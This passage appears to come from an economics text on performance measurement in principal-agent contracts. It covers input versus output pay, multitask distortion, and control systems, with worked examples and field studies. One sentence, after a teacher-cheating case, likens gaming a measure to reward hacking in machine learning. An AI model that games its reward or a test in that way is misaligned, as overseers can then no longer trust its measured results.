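In Prendergast's main model, the principal uses either an input measure or an output measure. Michael Raith's *Specific Knowledge and Performance Measurement* (2008) covers the case where she can base pay on both, and the agent is risk-averse and knows more than she does about the effects of his work. Raith found that using both is generally best, because pay for input limits the agent's risk, while only pay for output gives him a reason to use his knowledge.

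Suppose we change the linear model so that the owner can see exactly how hard the tomato grower works, but a unit of work produces two units of output on half the days and nothing on the other half. Only the grower can tell which kind of day it is. On average, a unit of work still produces one unit of output. As before, effort costs e²/2, the grower's risk aversion is r = 2, and the weather adds a variance of 1.5. Good and useless days roughly cancel out over a season, so only the weather makes his income risky.

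The owner pays β₁ per unit of output and β₂ per unit of effort. The grower then chooses effort of 2β₁ + β₂ on a good day and β₂ on a useless day.

| Contract | Rate on output, β₁ | Rate on effort, β₂ | Effort, good day | Effort, useless day | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effort only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Output only | 0.4 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Both | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 0.75 | 0.625 |
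| Owner also knows the day | none | none | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Paying for effort alone gets the right average amount of work, but half of it is wasted on days when it is useless. Paying for output alone wastes no effort, but the risk premium forces the owner to set a low rate, so the grower does too little on good days. The mixed contract moves some of his effort from useless days to good ones for a modest risk premium, but the owner still gets less than two-thirds of what she could if she knew what he knows.

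Unlike in the earlier model, the owner should base the grower's pay on the harvest even though she sees effort perfectly, because the harvest depends on whether the grower worked on the right days.

The best rates have a simple form. If v is the variance of what a unit of effort produces, which is 1 in this example, then

β₁ = v / (v + rσ²) and β₂ = 1 − β₁

More variation in the weather lowers the rate on output, as in the standard piece-rate formula. More variation in what effort produces raises it, because the grower's knowledge becomes more useful. If both variances double, the rate stays at 0.25. Measures of how much harvests or profits vary combine the two, so researchers who compare these measures with pay could find a positive relationship, a negative one, or none. Studies have found roughly this mix of results.

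### Whether the agent knows enough

These models assume that the agent knows exactly which task or day is best, but real agents may have only a rough idea. In the two-task example, if the agent's estimates have correlation ρ with the true payoffs, the gain from letting him choose falls from σ/√π to ρσ/√π. If ρ is 0.5, output pay is better only if σ exceeds about 1.77, twice the previous threshold. If ρ is zero, his choice is no better than a guess, and the principal gains nothing from paying to measure output.

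Mohanan, Donato and colleagues (2021), in *Different Strokes for Different Folks?*, compared paying for inputs with paying for outputs in an experiment on maternity care in rural Karnataka, in southern India. The researchers recruited 135 private providers who each handled at least two deliveries a month. They assigned 38 to an input contract, 53 to an output contract, and 44 to a comparison group with no incentive pay (*Designing Contracts for Healthcare Providers in India*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that specializes in randomized trials).

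The input contract paid providers for improving care during pregnancy, childbirth and the period afterward. The output contract paid them for reducing three major causes of maternal death: post-partum hemorrhage (heavy bleeding after birth), pre-eclampsia (a dangerous condition involving high blood pressure) and sepsis (a severe reaction to infection). It also paid a bonus if none of the provider's newborn patients died. Under either contract, a provider could earn up to about $2,700, a little over 15% of a specialist doctor's salary in the state. All providers, including those in the comparison group, received official guidelines on good maternity care.

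About a year later, the researchers surveyed the providers and 2,895 mothers. The table gives the results as J-PAL reports them.

| | Input contract | Output contract |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in hemorrhage rate, percentage points | 8.4 | 7.4 |
| Fall as a share of the comparison rate | 23% | 20% |
| Average payment per provider | $252 | $1,033 |
| Payment per percentage point | $30 | $140 |

The two contracts worked about equally well on hemorrhage, but the output contract cost four times as much. Some of that gap presumably depends on the payment rates and baselines the researchers chose, so the ratio doesn't apply to output contracts in general. The similar effect on patients is what the theory predicts when the right actions are already known and providers have little private knowledge that an output contract could draw on. Official guidelines already described good care, and providers in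 both groups gave more of the medicines that reduce bleeding.

Neither contract reduced sepsis, pre-eclampsia or newborn deaths. Almost all providers already wore gloves, and many thought that deaths after birth depended mainly on what families did at home. J-PAL suggests that providers on the output contract may have concentrated on preventing bleeding because they felt they could control it. If so, they used their knowledge sensibly, but the bonus had no effect on outcomes they didn't know how to improve.

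The more direct test is whether skilled providers gained more from being free to choose. Under the input contract, providers did equally well regardless of their qualifications. Under the output contract, hemorrhage fell by 11 percentage points more among providers with advanced obstetric training than among the less qualified, and the better-trained providers seemed more likely to try new ways of delivering care. This is what one would expect from Prendergast's argument. The evidence is thin, though, because it comes from splitting a group of 53 providers, and in their published article, Mohanan and colleagues claim only that better-qualified providers "may have performed better" under output pay.

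The researchers also divided providers by personality. Output pay cut the hemorrhage rate by 13.3 percentage points among less conscientious providers but had no effect among more conscientious ones, who presumably were already doing what they could. It cut the rate by 13 points among emotionally stable providers but had no effect among anxious ones. With groups this small, splitting the sample several ways can easily produce a difference by chance.

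Even the main comparison may depend on the analysis. *Improving maternal and child health programmes in India*, a summary from 3ie, which funds impact evaluations, appears to describe an earlier report on the same experiment. In that account, input contracts cut hemorrhage by 28% and output contracts had no such effect. Input pay worked in both versions, but the finding that output pay worked as well is less secure.

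Schoolchildren are a harder case for output pay because they may not know how to improve their results. Roland Fryer's *Financial Incentives and Student Achievement* (2011) reports randomized trials in more than 200 American city schools. In Dallas, second-graders earned $2 for each book they read if they passed a short quiz on it. In New York, students earned money for their scores on a series of tests, up to $25 per test in fourth grade and $50 in seventh. In Chicago, ninth-graders earned money for their grades, with $50 for an A, but received half of it only if they graduated.

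A working paper from the year before had presented these trials as evidence that paying pupils for inputs works and paying them for results doesn't. The published article was more cautious, reporting that the average effect on achievement was statistically indistinguishable from zero in every city and that the trials were too small to rule out effects large enough to justify the cost. The only significant gain was among English-speaking pupils in Dallas, who were paid for reading. The comparison between input and output pay is also rough, since the three cities paid children of different ages different amounts for different things.

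When researchers asked children in New York how they could earn more, the children tended to mention test-taking habits, such as reading the questions more carefully. Few talked about studying more or asking a teacher for help. They wanted the money but had little idea how to turn effort into a higher score. A child in Dallas could earn $2 without knowing how reading improves comprehension, because the adults who designed the program had already chosen the method.

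## When only part of the work is measured

If a school pays a child for each book she reads but nothing for arithmetic, she may do less arithmetic. Holmstrom and Milgrom built their 1991 model around a similar worry about teachers. Supporters of tying teachers' pay to test scores expected teachers to work harder. Opponents thought teachers would neglect whatever the tests leave out, such as curiosity and good writing, and that a fixed wage would be better. In the model, either side can be right, depending on how much the untested teaching is worth and how readily teachers shift effort between tested and untested teaching.

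### Two tasks and one measure

Suppose a teacher puts effort e₁ into basic skills and e₂ into higher-order thinking. A test measures basic skills with some error, x = e₁ + ε, and nothing measures thinking. The work is worth B(e₁, e₂) to the school and costs the teacher C(e₁, e₂). Subscripts show the effect of a little more effort:

- B₁ and B₂ are what the school gains from an extra unit of each kind of teaching.
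- C₁ and C₂ are what an extra unit of each costs the teacher.
- C₁₁ and C₂₂ are how fast each of those costs climbs as he does more of the same task.
- C₁₂ is how much an extra unit of one task raises the cost of the next unit of the other. It is positive if both draw on the same limited energy.

In the one-task model, the agent does nothing without a piece rate. Here a teacher on a fixed wage does some of both tasks, because Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people like working, up to a point.

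With pay of w = α + βx, the teacher adds basic skills until C₁ = β. Thinking skills earn him nothing extra, so he adds those until C₂ = 0. Now suppose the school raises β slightly. He teaches more basic skills, which makes teaching thinking more tiring, and he cuts it by C₁₂/C₂₂ for every extra unit of basic skills. The school therefore gains B₁ from the extra unit but loses B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂. Setting the net gain against the larger risk premium gives the best rate:

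β = (B₁ − B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

The numerator is the value of an extra unit of measured work minus the value of the unmeasured work it displaces. The denominator lowers the rate to account for noise, as in the one-task model, but with C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂ in place of c″. Subtracting C₁₂²/C₂₂ makes noise matter a little less, because a teacher who can take effort from another task responds more strongly to a given rate. The school therefore gets the same extra teaching with less of his pay at risk.

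Suppose there is no noise, so the denominator is 1 and only the numerator matters. Let C₁₁ = C₂₂ = 1 and C₁₂ = 0.5, so that each extra unit of basic skills displaces half a unit of thinking. On a fixed wage, the teacher does one unit of each. The last two columns show how much surplus the school and teacher gain or lose compared with the fixed wage when a unit of basic skills is worth 1.

| Piece rate | Basic skills | Thinking skills | Change in surplus, thinking worth 1 | Change in surplus, thinking worth 3 |
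|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.33 | 1.33 | −0.50 | +0.17 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.67 | 0.67 | +0.17 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 2.33 | 0.33 | 0 | −1.33 |

If both kinds of teaching are worth 1, the best rate is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. A rate of 1, which would be ideal if basic skills were the whole job, does no better than a fixed wage. If teaching thinking is worth 3 instead, the best rate is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. Any bonus for basic skills then gives a worse result than a fixed wage, even though those skills are still useful and the test still measures them perfectly.

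A negative rate means paying the teacher less when his pupils do well. That won't work if he can lower their scores without effort, for example by telling them to leave answers blank. The school's best choice is then a rate of zero.

With the noise and risk aversion of the earlier worked example (r = 2, σ² = 1.5) and both tasks worth 1, the rate falls from 0.5 to about 0.15, compared with 0.25 in the one-task model. If C₁₂ were −0.5 instead, perhaps because preparing one kind of lesson helps with the other, the best rate without noise would be 1.5. The school would pay more for basic skills than they are worth because the bonus would also increase the teaching of thinking.

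The school might also find a rough way to measure thinking, such as marking essays. Holmstrom and Milgrom's general formula then gives a rate for each measure. Suppose the test is still exact, both tasks are worth 1, and k is the teacher's risk aversion times the variance of the essay marks. The rate on the test is 1 − 0.5k/(1 + k) and the rate on the essays is 1/(1 + k). If the essay marks are exact, both rates are 1. If k is 1, they are 0.75 and 0.5, and if k is 3, they are about 0.63 and 0.25. As the essay marks get noisier, the rates approach 0.5 and zero. The best rate on the test therefore depends on how precisely the essays are marked, so the school can't choose it by looking at the test alone.

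### When a fixed wage is best

Home renovations often finish late, to homeowners' distress, yet their contracts seldom reward builders for finishing on time. Such rewards are common in commercial construction. Holmstrom and Milgrom explain the difference with an extreme version of the model.

A contractor spends t₁ hours on things the homeowner can't measure, such as courtesy, attention to detail and helpful advice, and t₂ hours on finishing quickly, which she can measure. He cares only about his total hours and is happy to work T hours for a fixed fee. The job is worth B(t₁, t₂) to her. More of either raises its value, but a job done with no care is worth nothing, so B(0, t₂) = 0. Holmström and Milgrom (1991) prove that the best linear contract has no bonus for speed, even if the contractor is risk-neutral.

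With a rate of zero, he works T hours and doesn't mind how he divides them, so he divides them as she asks. She picks the best split, so the surplus is the largest possible value of B(t₁, T − t₁), minus C(T). Since some care gives the job some value, the surplus is more than −C(T).

With a positive rate, an hour spent on speed earns him money and an hour spent on care doesn't, though both are equally tiring. He therefore spends every hour on speed, and the job is worth nothing. The surplus is minus the cost of his hours, minus any risk premium, so it can't exceed −C(T), because his cost is lowest at T hours.

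With a negative rate, he spends no time on speed and T hours on care. The homeowner could have asked for that under a fixed fee without putting his pay at risk, so she gains nothing.

For example, suppose he will work 40 hours for the fee and the job is worth 10 × t₁ × (20 + t₂) dollars. The best split is 30 hours of care (t₁) and 10 of speed (t₂), which makes the job worth $9,000. A bonus of even $1 per hour of speed would lead him to spend all 40 hours on speed, and the job would be worth nothing. Such a small bonus has this effect because he can swap hours one for one. The teacher in the earlier example swaps less easily, so a small bonus harms his school little.

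On this account, commercial builders can have bonuses for punctuality because commercial construction is more standardized and buyers can specify and check quality. Holmstrom and Milgrom acknowledge another plausible explanation, which is that homeowners often change the design partway through, and this would nullify a clause about the completion date. They also point out that manufacturers who use piece rates tend to monitor quality carefully.

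### Changing the job instead of the pay

A principal who can't pay for unmeasured work can still encourage it by reducing what the agent gains from other activities. Holmstrom and Milgrom consider several ways to do this.

The principal can change who owns the asset that the work affects. A tomato grower who earns a rate per crate and leaves after one season has little reason to look after the soil, so the landowner may do better with a fixed wage and instructions. If the grower owns the land, he bears the loss from any damage. A high rate on the crop is then safe, and may be needed to keep him from sparing the soil too much and growing too little. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this to explain why franchisees, who kept at least 90% of sales at McDonald's and Burger King, have stronger incentives than the managers of company-owned stores. It also fits Erin Anderson and David Schmittlein's finding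 that electronics companies were more likely to employ their own salespeople where individual sales were hard to measure.

A principal can also forbid competing activities. Suppose an employee's work is worth $40 an hour to the company, and he could run personal errands during the day. Spending t hours on errands is worth 60t − 20t² dollars to him, so the first few minutes are worth the most. The company can ban errands or allow them, but it can't limit the time he spends on them. In the model, his pay rate determines the total time he spends on work and errands, so every hour of errands is an hour less work.

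He runs errands until another hour of them is worth no more to him than the commission he would earn by working. If the commission comes to $12 an hour, he spends 1.2 hours on errands. They are worth $43.20 to him but cost the company $48 of work, so the company should ban them. At $32 an hour, he spends only 0.7 hours on errands. They are worth $32.20 to him and cost the company $28 of work, so the company should allow them. The company should ban errands only if the commission is below $20 an hour.

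So the better the company can measure his work, the higher the rate it can pay and the more freedom it can give him. Holmstrom and Milgrom see the rigid rules of bureaucracies as a sensible response to work that is hard to measure. These rules can look perverse, since the company may allow a fairly useless activity and forbid a more valuable one that employees would spend too long on. Holmstrom and Milgrom also predict that people who work from home, where the company can't enforce such rules, should have stronger performance pay.

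A third remedy is to split the job. An employee who can move his time freely between tasks has to earn the same for an extra hour on each, or he will drop those that pay less. If one of his tasks is hard to measure, a strong incentive on all of them is expensive. When r is 2, a rate of 0.5 requires a risk premium of 0.025 on a task whose measure has a variance of 0.1, but 2.5 on one with a variance of 10. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that the principal should give the easily measured tasks to one worker at a high rate and the others to a second worker at a low rate. The second worker should also do less work, even if the two are equally able. They also find that no two workers should share responsibility for a task, because both would need a risk premium for the same noise.

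Schools might separate easily measured work from the rest by having different teachers teach basic skills and thinking. But Holmstrom and Milgrom admit that their model exaggerates how freely an employer can divide work. A factory can't have one worker make a clock quickly and another make the same clock carefully. Corts (2007) considers teams as an alternative. If each salesperson both sells and looks after customers, and the company measures only each person's sales, it can't control how they divide their effort between the two. Teams give the manager more measures to use, although individual accountability is better when workers dislike risk and aren't sure how able their teammates are.

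The principal can also choose a different agent. In *The Value of Non-Value-Maximizing Managers*, Chaigneau, Edmans and Sahuguet (2026) consider a company that cares about both profit and social impact but can measure profit better. They show that the company may do best to hire a manager who cares more about impact than the investors do, because it can then tie pay strongly to profit without the manager neglecting impact.

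### A precise measure that points the wrong way

The measure in the teacher's case leaves out a whole task, but a measure can also cover the right task and still reward effort at the wrong times. Steven Kerr described the general problem in a 1975 management article, *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B*. Autor says economists had no language for the problem until George Baker formalized it in 1992.

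Baker's is the model, described earlier, in which the agent finds out only after signing how much good his effort will do. He is risk-neutral, and the principal can't write a contract on the value he creates, so she pays on a measure. Let V′ be the value that an extra unit of effort creates on a given day and P′ the amount it adds to the measure. The agent works until his marginal cost equals βP′, so he responds to P′ and ignores V′. If his marginal cost rises at a steady rate and the measure rises in proportion to effort, the best piece rate is

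β = E[V′P′] / E[P′²]

where E means the average over all days. Suppose the tomato grower has two kinds of day, equally common. On thinning days he removes some of the fruit so that the rest tastes better, and a unit of effort adds $10 of value but only $5 to the measured crop. On watering days it adds $5 of value but $10 to the measured crop. Averaged over both, effort adds $7.50 to each, and the scales are perfectly accurate. The formula gives a rate of 50/62.5, or 0.8.

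If effort costs e²/2, the grower puts in 4 units on thinning days and 8 on watering days, so he works twice as hard on the days when his effort does half as much good. The average surplus is $20 a day, compared with $31.25 if he chose his effort according to its true value.

If the owner could see the grower's effort, she could pay him $7.50 a unit every day. He would do 7.5 units a day, for a surplus of about $28, which is better than she gets by paying on an exact measure of the crop. Autor shows that she can do better still by paying on both, with a negative rate on the crop. She would pay $7.50 per unit of effort, deduct $1 for every dollar by which the crop exceeded what that effort usually produces, and add $1 for every dollar by which it fell short. The grower would then earn $10 a unit on thinning days and $5 on watering days, exactly what his effort is worth. The match is exact only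 because value and weight move in exactly opposite directions in this example.

Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, describes a measure by two separate properties, distortion and risk. The distinction has a simple geometric form, which Budde (2006), in *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks*, adapts from Baker's work. Suppose an agent has two tasks, and a unit of each adds d₁ and d₂ to true value and y₁ and y₂ to the measure. Draw (d₁, d₂) and (y₁, y₂) as two arrows from the same point. The principal wants effort to go in the direction of the first arrow, but a piece rate sends it in the direction of the second. A higher rate gets more effort without changing the direction. If θ is the angle between the arrows and each task costs a²/2, where a is the effort on that task, the best linear contract gives

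surplus = first-best surplus × cos²θ × 1/(1 + rσ²/(y₁² + y₂²))

The cos²θ term is the loss from distortion, and the last term is the loss from risk. In the table, the principal values both tasks equally (d₁ = d₂ = 1).

| What the measure adds up | y₁, y₂ | rσ² | Share of first-best surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 only, exactly | 1, 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Both tasks equally, with noise | 1, 1 | 1 | 67% |
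| Both tasks, task 1 counted double, exactly | 2, 1 | 0 | 90% |
| Task 1, falling when the agent does task 2 | 1, −0.5 | 0 | 10% |

The noisy measure of both tasks does better than the exact measure of one as long as rσ² is below 2. Measuring task 1 more precisely wouldn't help, since that measure already has no noise. The grower's two kinds of day fit the same formula if we treat them as two tasks. The arrows are then (10, 5) and (5, 10), so cos²θ is 0.64, and 64% of $31.25 is $20.

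Budde warns that this angle is a reliable way to judge a measure only if the tasks are equally costly and don't affect each other's cost. In his example, the principal values only task 1, but doing task 2 makes task 1 easier. A measure that counts both equally has a cos²θ of only 0.5, but it achieves 75% of the first-best surplus when the agent is risk-neutral, because he should do some of task 2 anyway. Budde concludes that a principal should judge a measure by the actions it leads to, not by how closely it resembles her goal.

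*Performance Measure Properties and Incentives* (2004), an analysis of bonus contracts for managers of car dealerships, found that companies tended to base the main bonus on the best available measure, judged by its risk, distortion and potential for manipulation. They then appeared to use other measures to balance the incentives created by the main bonus.

### Tests of quantity against quality

To test the theory, researchers need to see work that the employer doesn't. Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2015) did this in *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, which followed 126 workers in five factories in Fujian, China, between 2009 and 2012. The workers did simple jobs such as packing clocks and alarms. Managers recorded how much each worker produced but checked at most 5% of the products for quality, without noting who had made them. The researchers secretly hired inspectors to count each worker's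 mistakes.

After a baseline period, every worker had one round with a bonus and one without, and half the workers got the bonus first. Workers earned the bonus for each unit they produced above an hourly target, which was typically about 24% more than the average worker had been producing. In one session, the average bonus came to about 40% of base pay. In the round without a bonus, workers got a letter encouraging them to work hard, so that any effect of simply receiving a letter would show up in both rounds.

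Output rose 25.6% above the baseline with the bonus and 9.4% with the letter alone. The average defect rate was 0.9% in the baseline, 1.2% with the letter and 1.6% with the bonus. After adjusting for differences between workers, the researchers estimated that the bonus raised the defect rate by 61% relative to the baseline, while the letter had no significant effect. So workers could speed up somewhat without making more mistakes, and the bonus apparently made them less careful. The size of the increase in defects is less certain than its direction. A quarter of the hourly records had no defects, and the raw difference in defects between the bonus and the letter was significant only at the 10% level.

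Defects were rare even with the bonus, and output minus defects still rose. Hong and colleagues didn't examine whether the factories made more money, which would depend on the size of the bonus and the cost of a faulty clock.

The result also depended on how each factory already paid its workers. Three paid a flat hourly wage, and two paid mainly piece rates.

| Effect of the bonus | Flat hourly wage | Piece rate |
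|---|---|---|
| Output, relative to the letter alone | +29.0 points | +3.7 points |
| Defect rate | +97% | No significant change |

Hong and colleagues suggest that piece-rate workers were already close to their limit, so a further bonus had little effect on speed or care. The researchers didn't assign factories to a pay system at random, so other differences between the factories could contribute to the result, although managers told the researchers that the workers were similar. In the published article, Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2018) likewise report a significant loss of quality only among workers on flat pay.

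Most earlier tests had found little or no trade-off, and Hong and colleagues think this is because the employer could usually see the unrewarded work. In an earlier experiment at one of the same factories, Hossain and List paid bonuses for quantity on tasks where managers could also observe quality, and quality didn't suffer. Raj Chetty, Emmanuel Saez and Laszlo Sandor paid referees at the *Journal of Public Economics* to submit their reports on time. The referees were faster, and their advice to the editor, who knew their names, was just as good. Their reports to the papers' authors, who didn't know who the referees were, became slightly shorter.

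Edward Lazear's *Performance Pay and Productivity* (2000) describes the best-known case of a piece rate that worked. When Safelite, an American company that replaces car windshields, switched its installers from hourly pay to piece rates, output per worker rose by 44%. About half of that came from the same installers doing more work. The company could pay a high rate for speed because installers had to redo defective windshields at their own cost, which discouraged rushed, poor-quality work.

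Teachers have sometimes avoided the predicted distortion without any such penalty. Hong and colleagues cite an experiment in India by Karthik Muralidharan and Venkatesh Sundararaman that paid teachers for their pupils' results. The pupils did better on what the program rewarded without doing worse on the rest. The multitask model allows for this if work on one task makes the other easier, as it might when a child who reads better also finds science easier. C₁₂ is then negative, and a bonus for one subject can improve both.

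A teacher can also raise scores without teaching. In 1989 a ninth-grade teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, was caught giving her classes the answers to a statewide test to improve her performance rating. In Baker's terms, cheating raises the measure but adds nothing to true value, so the measure becomes more distorted as cheating gets easier. Reward hacking in machine learning is a similar problem.

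In *Rotten Apples* (2003), Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt estimated how common such cheating was in Chicago's public schools. They looked for classrooms with unexpected jumps in test scores and suspicious patterns in the pupils' answers, and concluded that serious cheating by teachers or administrators happened in at least 4 to 5% of elementary classrooms each year. Cheating also seemed to respond strongly to fairly small changes in incentives.

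## Monitoring conduct: when behavior-based contracts work

A school that doesn't trust its test scores could send someone to watch lessons instead, but that only helps if the observer can tell good teaching from bad. Economists usually ask what it costs to observe the work, while organization theorists, who came to the same choice separately, first ask whether an observer would know what to look for.

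### Two questions about a job

Ouchi (1979), in *A Conceptual Framework for the Design of Organizational Control Mechanisms*, sorts jobs into four types by whether the organization knows which conduct produces the result and whether it can measure the result.

| | Result is measurable | Result is hard to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Right conduct is known | Either method works (Apollo moon program) | Monitor conduct (tin-can plant) |
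| Right conduct isn't known | Measure results (women's boutique) | Neither works (research laboratory) |

At a tin-can plant, engineers understand the process completely. If the workers and machines do what they should, good cans come out and nobody has to look at them. (The example is a little odd, since cans are easy to inspect.)

In a fashion boutique, by contrast, nobody can write rules for choosing dresses that will sell, but the owner can record each buyer's sales, profit margin, stock turnover and markdowns on leftover dresses.

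The Apollo program could have monitored either conduct or results. Its engineers could specify every step of the trip, and they had a perfect measure of the result, because the capsule either came back or it didn't. Ouchi thinks an organization in this position should choose whichever method is cheaper. Measuring the result would have revealed a failure only after the crew was lost, and one failure would have been intolerably expensive, so hundreds of ground controllers monitored every step.

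In a corporate research laboratory, neither monitoring behavior nor measuring output works, because no set of rules leads to a breakthrough and people may take 10 or even 50 years to appreciate a discovery. Ouchi says that such a laboratory relies on choosing people whose long training has taught them to want the right things, and on encouraging rituals that express those values, such as seminars, professional meetings and journal articles. He calls this clan control, and says it also suits hospitals. Clan control requires that the agent's goals already be close to the principal's. In his view, people who work together must either trust each other or monitor each other closely.

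Ouchi did fieldwork at a parts distributor whose purchasing department bought about 100,000 different items a year with 22 employees, while its warehouse needed about 1,400. He attributes the gap largely to how each department was controlled. Purchasing agents could compare bids without investigating how suppliers worked, but warehouse foremen had to watch people pick and pack. The headcounts are weak evidence for this, since moving boxes takes many workers however they are supervised. Managers were a larger share of the staff in purchasing (3 of 22) than in the warehouse (about 150 of 1,400).

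### Conditions that favor each kind of pay

Ouchi's two questions leave out risk. The management scholar Kathleen Eisenhardt combined them with principal-agent theory, and her *Agency Theory* (1989) presents the result as a list of propositions. The table gives the main ones.

| As this increases | Pay should depend more on | Because |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about outcomes | Input | The agent needs a larger risk premium |
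| Agent's risk aversion | Input | The agent needs a larger risk premium |
| Principal's risk aversion | Output | She wants to pass some risk to the agent |
| Conflict between their goals | Output | The agent needs a stronger incentive |
| Task programmability | Input | Conduct is easier to observe and judge |
| Measurability of the outcome | Output | There is something reliable to pay for |
| Length of the relationship | Input | The principal learns more about the agent |

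Task programmability is how fully the principal can specify the right behavior in advance. It turns Ouchi's first question into a matter of degree. A cashier's job is highly programmable, and a technology entrepreneur's isn't.

The propositions often conflict, and the list doesn't rank them. An entrepreneur's results are very uncertain, which favors a salary, but nobody can write down what she should do each day, which favors a share in the company. The first proposition is also a prediction of the linear model, and Prendergast's tally of the evidence found little support for it.

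Eisenhardt had already tried to find out which conditions mattered most. For *Control* (1985), she approached all 95 specialty stores in a shopping center near San Francisco and got usable answers from 54, which sold goods ranging from cameras to cheese. She classed 21 stores as using output-based pay because their salespeople earned commission, which was always at least 30% of their pay. The other 33 paid a salary or an hourly wage.

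She measured four things about each store:

- **Task programmability.** She asked how much service customers got, how much effort they put into choosing, how long a salesperson spent with each buyer, and how long it took to learn the job. More service meant a less programmable job.
- **Ease of supervision.** She used the store's floor area, its number of employees, and the number of salespeople per supervisor.
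- **Cost of measuring sales.** She assumed that commissions were more of a burden to administer in small chains and family firms.
- **Business risk.** She used the number of local competitors and the failure rate for that kind of merchandise.

Programmability, supervision, the cost of measuring sales and risk all affected pay in the predicted direction. Together they explained about half the variation and sorted 45 of the 54 stores correctly, while guessing "salary" every time would have been right for 33. Programmability mattered most. Its F-statistic, which shows how much a variable adds to the prediction, was 27.8, compared with 6.1 for supervision, 4.7 for the cost of measuring sales and 3.6 for risk, which was significant only at the 10% level.

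The result is less decisive than it looks, partly because Eisenhardt tested the model on the same stores she used to fit it. It would probably do worse on new ones. Her measure of programmability may also capture how much a salesperson can affect sales. If customers pick their own goods and pay at a counter, a commission can hardly raise sales, however easy the job is to describe.

Ouchi and Maguire (1975), in *Organizational Control*, studied employees at five levels of hierarchy and concluded that monitoring conduct and measuring output don't substitute for each other. Eisenhardt found that the smaller store chains, for which commissions were expensive to run, tended to supervise their staff more closely, which suggests that monitoring does substitute for measuring output.

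Researchers have tested these ideas mainly on sales jobs. In 1987, Erin Anderson and Richard Oliver described a continuum of ways to manage a sales force. At one end, managers treat revenue as a sufficient measure of a salesperson's ability and give little direction. At the other, they monitor and direct how salespeople sell. Their 1994 follow-up, *An Empirical Test of the Consequences of Behavior- and Outcome-Based Sales Control Systems*, surveyed a diverse sample of sales representatives and found that the type of control was related to how the representatives felt and thought about their work. Since the study relied on the representatives' own perceptions, it can't show whether a system changes people's attitudes or attracts people who already have them.

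The review *30 years later* concludes that no single system is best for every firm, partly because selling to businesses differs from selling to consumers. It offers 23 propositions for researchers to test.

### Who keeps the profit

Khalil and Lawarree (1995), in *Input Versus Output Monitoring*, found that when effort and output cost the same to monitor, the principal's better choice depends mainly on who is the residual claimant, meaning the party that keeps whatever is left after the agreed payment. The principal should monitor effort if she is the residual claimant and output if the agent is.

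Suppose, for example, that half of all tomato growers are able and half are ordinary, and only the growers know which they are. A unit of effort produces two units of crop for an able grower and one for an ordinary grower. Effort e costs either of them e²/2, luck doesn't affect the crop, and neither has a better offer elsewhere. Average surplus is highest, at 1.25, when the able grower puts in two units of effort and the ordinary grower one. The table shows the most the owner can earn on average.

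| | Owner monitors effort | Owner measures the crop |
|---|---|---|
| Owner keeps the crop | 1.25 | 1.14 |
| Grower keeps the crop and pays the owner | 1.00 | 1.14 |

If the owner keeps the crop and can observe effort, she can pay each grower just enough to compensate him for his effort. That amount doesn't depend on his ability, so an able grower gains nothing by pretending to be ordinary. The owner can ask each grower how able he is, request the right amount of work and keep the whole surplus.

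If the principal sees only the crop, an able grower can pose as an ordinary one, much as Sappington's agent could treat a good season as a bad one. She again has to leave the able grower a rent, which she limits by asking the ordinary grower for a smaller crop (0.57 instead of 1).

Monitoring effort works badly when the grower keeps the crop. An able grower who puts in the same effort as an ordinary one harvests twice as much and keeps the extra. In this example, the owner's best plan is to charge so much that ordinary growers refuse. Measuring the crop works better because the payment can then depend on the able grower's larger harvest. It gives the owner the same 1.14 whoever keeps the crop, since the payment can be based on the harvest whether she pays the grower or the grower pays her.

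In 1985, Eric Maskin and John Riley compared monitoring input with monitoring output when the agent keeps the profit, and favored monitoring output. According to Goodhue's *Input Control and Common Risk* (1998), they did so because able agents work harder when nothing distorts their incentive to produce a little more. Khalil and Lawarree add that if the parties can choose who keeps the profit, the principal should keep it when she monitors input.

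### Controlling the feed as well as the work

Even a principal who can't see effort can often control the materials. Chicken processors supply their growers with chicks and feed, and specify the equipment. Fruit and vegetable processors often decide when farmers plant and which chemicals they use. Goodhue argues that this control reduces the rents of able growers, even when the growers are just as capable of choosing the materials.

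Suppose a grower's output is his ability times the square root of feed times effort. Ability is 1 for an ordinary grower and 2 for an able one, and a unit of either feed or effort costs $1. The processor wants 10 units of chicken from an ordinary grower, who can produce them most cheaply with 10 units of feed and 10 of effort. The last column shows what an able grower would gain by taking the ordinary grower's contract. The processor must leave him this amount as rent in his own contract.

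| Who chooses the feed | Feed | Ordinary grower's effort | Cost of feed and effort | Able grower's rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grower | 10 | 10 | $20.00 | $10.00 |
| Processor | 10 | 10 | $20.00 | $7.50 |
| Processor | 12 | 8.33 | $20.33 | $6.25 |

In the first row, the processor pays $20 and the grower buys his own feed. An able grower can produce the 10 units with 5 of feed and 5 of effort, so he clears $10. In the second row, the processor delivers 10 units of feed and pays $10 for the work. The able grower needs only 2.5 units of effort, but he can no longer save on feed. He clears $7.50, so he gains less by pretending to be less able.

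The third row shows why the processor should supply more feed than the cheapest method requires. Two extra units raise the cost of production by $0.33 but cut the rent by $1.25, because production then depends less on effort, where ability gives an advantage. If half the growers are able, the best amount is about 13.2 units. Goodhue also finds that the processor will ask ordinary growers for more chicken, since each unit now involves a smaller rent. Goodhue and Simon, in *Input Control and Information Asymmetry*, similarly find that the principal's profit and output rise when she controls the non-labor input.

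The argument assumes that the processor knows as much about raising chickens as the grower does. Goodhue notes that a principal who knows less may do better to let the agent choose the materials and pay part of the cost. Feed contracts also have other explanations. Some early contractors were feed companies whose customers couldn't pay their debts, and supplying feed shifts price risk from the grower to the processor.

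### How closely to look

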